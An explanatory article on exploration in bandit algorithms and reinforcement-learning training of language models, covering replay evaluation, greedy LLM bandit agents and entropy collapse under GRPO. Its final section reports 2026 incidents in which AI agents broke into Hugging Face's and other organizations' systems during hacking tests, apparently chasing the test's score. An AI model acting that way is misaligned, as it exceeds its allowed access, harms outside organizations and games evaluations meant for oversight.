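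*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used these records to test new algorithms without showing their choices to anyone. The method, called replay, goes through past visits in order. If the algorithm picks the article the visitor saw, the visit counts and the algorithm learns from whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, the method discards the visit. With 20 articles in the pool, about one visit in 20 would count, so 33 million records would leave about 1.65 million.

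Replay gives a fair result because the random draw did not depend on the visitor. A site that had mostly shown popular articles would have to weight each matching visit by one over the recorded probability, as in the correction above.

On a dataset of more than 33 million events, Li and colleagues' algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit method that ignored information about visitors and articles, equivalent to a rise from, for example, 40 clicks per thousand visits to 45. The advantage was larger when data were scarcer, which makes sense because information about one article or visitor is then more useful for predicting clicks for others.

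The experiment provides little information about how exploration affected users. Visitors in the random bucket saw less interesting articles so that later tests could run on their records. If the best article would have drawn 50 clicks per thousand visits and a random one drew 30, a million random visits would produce 20,000 fewer clicks. But clicks don't measure whether a reader was pleased with the article or felt misled by its headline, and researchers can't use replay to test whether an algorithm's choices would make people visit less often. The editors limited the possible harm, because even a random choice came from articles they had approved.

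### Near-greedy choice with varied users

Researchers have also tested bandit algorithms on data where they know the reward for every action. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) used more than 500 classification datasets, in which each case has a known correct label. Each algorithm received a case, chose a label and then received only the information of whether that label was right. A method that favours uncertain actions did best overall, but greedy choice with no deliberate exploration was a close second. This agrees with the theory that varied cases can give a greedy algorithm the evidence it would otherwise lack.

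Since Bietti and colleagues knew every label, they could count the algorithms' mistakes exactly, including those caused by exploring. This isn't possible on a live service, where nobody can observe what a user would have done with a different recommendation. But the mistakes in their comparison harmed nobody and all counted equally, so it can't show how much exploration is worth when some mistakes are serious. Greedy choice may also do worse on a news site, where new articles arrive hourly and the algorithm must try them before they go out of date.

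In 2025, researchers at Spotify described a contextual bandit that adjusts the mix of music, podcasts and audiobooks on a user's home page based on circumstances such as the time of day. They reported that users engaged more with the page in online tests, especially with podcasts. Even when engagement rises on average, some users can get a worse page while the algorithm is learning. To measure that loss, a service would need a randomly chosen comparison group that gets no exploratory recommendations, and would need to track outcomes such as cancelled subscriptions as well as engagement.

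## Language models as choosers and as learners

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it scores each token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token from the softmax of those scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a task with states. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state with certainty, so all the randomness comes from the draw.

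A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing text, so a high score initially means that people often write that token in similar contexts, not that it leads to high reward. Later training on rewards can shift the scores towards tokens that lead to success.

A language model can vary its wording without varying its actions. Suppose a model chooses among ten buttons by writing some reasoning and then naming a button. If it picks evenly between two synonyms at 20 places in the reasoning, it can write about a million different texts and still name the same button at the end of each. In that case, the entropy of the text is at least 20 × ln 2, or about 14, while the entropy of the choice is zero.

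Raising the temperature is a clumsy way to vary the choice, because it affects every token the model writes, including its reasoning. Suppose the reasoning favours the blue button, and at a temperature of 1 "blue" has a probability of 99.9% while the other nine buttons share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2, the model names another button about 9% of the time. Now suppose that at some point in the reasoning, one suitable token has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 10% equally. A temperature of 2 cuts the suitable token's probability to about 9%, so the reasoning would turn into nonsense before the model named any button.

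### Bandit problems in words

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave bandit problems to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. In one version, the model had 50 turns to choose among ten coloured buttons with unknown average rewards, and the prompt listed its choices and rewards so far. The evaluation used a temperature of zero, so exploration had to come almost entirely from the model's written reasoning.

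Over 64 problems, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten turns, because they kept choosing the best of the few they had already tried. Choosing uniformly at random would cover nearly all ten buttons in 50 turns.

This greediness reduces reward less than the coverage figures suggest. The average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the best of ten buttons averages 0.91, the best of six or seven about 0.87, and the best of four 0.80. If a model correctly identified the best button it had tried, incomplete coverage would reduce reward by about 0.04 per turn for the larger models and 0.11 for the smallest. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had lower regret than a UCB method after 50 turns, although they tried at most 45%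 of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. UCB has to use 20 of its 50 turns to try each button once.

Schmied and colleagues also found that the smallest model tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, even if that action's rewards were low. When the history repeated one action many times in a row, the model chose that action 96% of the time. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but mostly chose greedily instead.

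Knowing a good rule did not ensure that the model followed it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate each button's total and then act on the result. The calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even then, the model took that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it took the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

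Forcing the model to try every button once at the start was the most effective remedy in the comparison. With this help, the largest model almost matched UCB, so it could use evidence reasonably well once it had some. Schmied and colleagues also tried epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, and other values worked no better. It helped less, probably because it often missed the buttons the model ignored. If exploratory draws cover all ten buttons equally, a button the model would otherwise ignore has a 1% chance of being tried each turn, or about 40% over 50 turns. That would raise coverage from 6.5 buttons to about 8, and many of the first trials would come too late to be of much use.

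Further training also increased exploration. After 30,000 updates on rewards from bandit problems, the smallest model tried about half the buttons, though this share had fallen before it rose. An extra reward of 1 for trying a button for the first time raised the share to 70% and lowered regret further. Models trained to copy 32,000 runs of UCB reached about the same regret as UCB.

### Better exploiters

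Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that a model can have low average regret and still stop choosing the best arm in some runs. They trained Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on problems with five arms. The prompt gave the number of trials and the average reward for each arm. Some models in the table learned from the rewards themselves, some from worked examples of UCB, and some from a reward of 1 whenever they chose the same arm as UCB. The last column gives the share of runs in which the chooser never chose the best arm again after turn 150.

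| Chooser | Average reward over 300 turns | Took the arm with the best average so far | Abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before bandit training | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 92% | 4.7% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 96% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 98% | 25% |

Training raised the average reward by about a third at best, mostly by making the model exploit more. The original model never abandoned the best arm for good, but only because it never committed firmly to any arm. Each row covers 64 runs, so the difference between 9.4% and UCB's 4.7% is three runs, and the pattern across all the trained models is better evidence than any single comparison.

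The model that learned to match UCB usually wrote its own formula, which replaced the total number of turns in UCB's bonus with the number of times the model had taken that arm. In Chen and colleagues' version of UCB, an arm tried only twice has a bonus of 0.84 at turn 300 and would have 1.07 at turn 10,000. In the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the arm is tried again, so an arm that starts badly may never get a third trial.

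Chen and colleagues think the model learned this because a learner rewarded for matching UCB can collect most of the reward by choosing greedily. UCB takes the arm with the best average on 83% of the first 50 turns and more often later. Matching its few exploratory choices adds little to the total reward, although those choices prevent permanent mistakes.

### Names of actions and signs of rewards

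The names of actions affect a language model's choices, but not those of epsilon-greedy or softmax. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only their labels. Because the rewards were fixed, one trial of each arm was enough to identify the best. In some runs the labels were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matched correctly to the rewards or with the top and bottom labels swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0, for always taking the best arm, to 1, for always taking the worst.

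| Chooser | Random labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With swapped labels, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly kept choosing the arm called "Highest", which gave a reward of 25, and rarely discovered that another arm gave three times as much. Gemini usually tried all the arms, whatever their names. But it also did badly, with a regret of 0.56, when it had to recommend clothes to a user and its general knowledge pointed to the wrong item. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean nothing, but the jump from 0.00 to 0.79 is hard to explain by chance.

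The language models also explored far more when the rewards were negative, except where they were already trying everything. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75 but leaves every gap unchanged, so softmax over accurate estimates would choose exactly as before. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from ordinary text what a reward should look like, and treated a negative number as a sign that something was wrong.

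Warning the model that the labels might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both changes usually reduced regret when the labels were wrong and increased it when they were right. Anyone writing such a prompt therefore has to judge how far to trust the model's prior knowledge. If every test uses sensible labels, good results don't show whether the model learned from the rewards or just guessed from the names.

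### Comparison with people

Guiomar and colleagues gave people and language models a button game in which the best strategy was to keep testing whichever available button currently seemed most likely to be the biased one. The best models, such as GPT-5 mini, were about as accurate overall as people, but they achieved this in a different way.

Letting a model reason at length reduced its losses from misreading the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but its losses from poor choices of what to test by only 3.0. With this reasoning, several models interpreted their evidence at least as well as people did, which left the choice of tests as their weak point. The smaller improvement in choosing tests does not seem to come from too little reasoning, since one open model used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in each round of choosing a button to test, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the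 final answer.

Reasoning still made a large difference to some models' choices. GPT-5 without reasoning picked buttons to test almost regardless of the evidence. When it reasoned, the button it tested by the end of a 15-round game had on average a 61% probability of being the biased one, compared with 25% for a random pick.

These experiments don't support the claim that language models in general explore badly. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, the tests of labels used small or medium-sized models, and even GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest. Gemini's results suggest that newer models handle simple bandit problems well and fail in more specific ways. Bandit results from older models can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 do better still or rely even more on their prior assumptions.

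### Learning from sampled answers

Sampling matters even more when developers train a model on its own answers, because the model can learn only from answers it happens to write. In a common method for mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely.

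If an answer succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a probability of 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, of containing only failures. At a success rate of 0.1%, that probability is more than 98%.

A group of identical rewards provides no learning signal in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the standard methods. As Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, set it out, the method gives answer i an advantage of

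A(i) = (R(i) − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely. If one answer in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all the answers fail or all succeed, every numerator is zero and nothing changes. A problem the model solves 99% of the time is therefore as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

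Experiments in 2026 also show that a model can influence its own training by what it declines to try.

### Why success reduces variety

Reinforcing correct answers tends to concentrate probability on whichever correct approach was already the most common. Suppose methods A and B always give the right answer to a problem, and a model uses A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and makes a mistake the other 10%. Under the gradient rule for softmax policies described earlier, A's preference rises twice as fast as B's, because both earn the same reward but A is used twice as often. Following that rule exactly gives these results.

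| | Method A | Method B | Mistake | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Later | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Later still | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.31 |

A starts out twice as common as B and ends up ten times as common, although it is no better. Some of the drop in entropy comes from the fall in mistakes, and the rest comes from the decline of B. The reward does nothing to prevent that decline. Many developers penalize divergence from the original model, which by itself would favour the softmax around a base distribution, but Li and colleagues' runs had no such penalty.

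Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a small model to answer questions with a search engine and saw its average entropy per token fall from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. This is equivalent to going from an even choice among about 1.21 tokens to one among about 1.07. According to Verma, the answers within each group became alike and so did their rewards, which left little to learn from. The program kept running normally, so the failure was easy to miss. Verma recorded only the start and end of the fall and interpolated the curve between them, so its exact course is unknown.

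Raising the probability of successful tokens can increase entropy, although Verma writes that it lowers entropy by definition. If the only correct method starts at 10%, raising it to 50% increases the entropy of a two-way choice from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Entropy falls only once the probability passes 50%. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., May 2025) shows that, in general, entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to have higher advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do. In practice, a pretrained model's likely tokens are usually good ones, so entropy mostly falls.

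Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between entropy and performance across many training runs without any remedy:

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. Suppose accuracy is 20% when entropy is 0.6 and 36% when it has fallen to 0.2. The fitted curve then reaches 42% at an entropy of zero. The model would have used up most of its variety to gain 16 points and could gain at most 6 more.

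The formula describes these runs but doesn't show that low entropy causes accuracy. A model that always wrote the same wrong answer would have zero entropy and zero accuracy. The ceiling also need not hold if developers change the training method, as most of the remedies try to do.

### Keeping answers varied

Sampling at a higher temperature during training gives rare answers more chances to appear. This works only within narrow limits, because the extra randomness affects every token, including those where any change would be an error. Li and colleagues note that only about 20% of tokens strongly influence the course of the reasoning. In most other positions, the most likely token often has a probability above 90%.

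An entropy bonus rewards the model for staying uncertain. Verma tried two versions, and neither held entropy in a useful range. Entropy kept falling when the bonus was too small, and the model wrote noise when it was too large. The size of the vocabulary helps explain this. With 100,000 tokens, a uniformly random choice has an entropy of 11.5 nats. If the bonus adds up over an answer of 500 tokens, random text receives about 5,760 times the bonus rate. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any rate above about 0.00017 makes noise worth more than a correct answer with no variety. A model can also earn the bonus by varying its wording while always using the same method.

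A global bonus can have a stable setting, since in a bandit problem with accurate values a fixed bonus leads to a stable softmax policy. Verma's conclusion that no stable setting exists is therefore too strong as a general claim. Two failed versions on one task show only that the setting can be very hard to find.

Another remedy is to raise the limit on how much each update can increase a token's probability. GRPO and related methods often stop encouraging an increase once the probability is more than 20% above its old value. This holds back rare tokens more in absolute terms. A token at 1% gets no further encouragement above 1.2%, while one at 80% can go to 96%. With the limit raised to 28%, as Li and colleagues do, a token needs about 16 full-sized updates to get from 1% to 50%, instead of about 22. Verma found that a higher limit wasn't enough by itself.

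Cui and colleagues target the tokens that cause most of the fall in entropy, which are already likely and have a high advantage. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to them. Verma found that Clip-Cov kept entropy in a healthy range where four earlier versions of the search agent had failed. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The Clip-Cov version remained the best of the five, but it scored 30.8% overall in one evaluation and about 23.1% in a later one, and Verma hadn't established which score was right.

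Li and colleagues instead change the advantages in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, lowering them for answers to which the model gave high probability and raising them for answers to which it gave low probability. The adjustment also applies to wrong answers, so it must be small enough not to reward unlikely mistakes.

The table gives two measures of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is.

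| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 57.1% |
| GRPO | 37.6% | 54.7% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 43.3% | 68.5% |

The low pass@1 for KL-Cov doesn't necessarily count against the method. Li and colleagues ran the original program unchanged, but training was sometimes unstable, and they think the method is sensitive to its settings. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so the gains they report for it need an independent check.

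Rewarding whole sets of answers addresses the problem more directly. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the average reward of a set by a measure of how many different strategies it contains. Suppose that measure is the number of strategies divided by the number of answers. Four correct answers that all use the same strategy then score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Four answers that each use a different strategy score 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 if three are correct, and zero if none are. A wrong answer can therefore earn credit for using a new strategy, but only if other answers in the set are correct.

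The score counts strategies, so if the count is accurate, a model can't raise it just by swapping synonyms. Orney and colleagues use another language model to sort the answers by strategy. If that model counts new wording as a new strategy, training will favour answers that exploit the error, as with any faulty reward. The researchers report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematics problems.

### New abilities or sharper ones

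In Li and colleagues' comparison, GRPO raised pass@1 by 14 points but lowered pass@32 by more than 2 points. Because of such results, researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. Verma takes the second view and says that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model but does not expand what it can do.

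Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@32. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems 20% of the time, another 10 problems 5% of the time, and the remaining 40 never. Its pass@1 is 10.5% and its pass@32 is about 58%. If training raises the success rate on the first 50 problems to 95% but lowers it to zero on the next 10, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@32 falls to 50%. The model is then much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but slightly less useful to someone who can check 32.

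Li and colleagues' own method raised pass@32 well above that of the original model, which seems to favour the first view. But a higher pass@32 doesn't prove that the model has learned anything new either. If the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@32 on that problem is only 28%. Raising the success rate to 10% lifts pass@32 to 97%, even though the original model could already solve the problem given enough samples.

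The distinction also becomes less important when a task combines several skills. Suppose a problem has two parts and the original model gets each right 1% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a group of 16 answers would almost never contain a success. Training on easier problems that need only one of the parts might raise the success rate to 90% on each part, and to 81% on the whole problem. For practical purposes the model has gained an ability, although a critic could call this sharpening because each part was within the model's reach from the start. If every part of a solution has a negligible probability, however, random sampling won't find it, and developers have to supply examples, easier problems or intermediate rewards.

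### Incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployed models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

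Random variation is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack. According to an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining by accident, about 12 would have joined. An attack also needs many correct steps in a row, which random choices rarely produce. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which looks much more like competent pursuit of a high score than exploration that went wrong.

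Chance may still have decided which agent first had the idea, and messages between the agents could then have spread it. The evidence about motives is also limited, because it comes partly from what the agents wrote, and Guiomar and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer. An evaluation does not normally update the model, so any tendency to pursue the score must have come from earlier training or from the agents' instructions. In Anthropic's case, the faulty set-up of the tests was at least part of the cause. A lower temperature would have done little to prevent either incident if the models already favoured the harmful actions.
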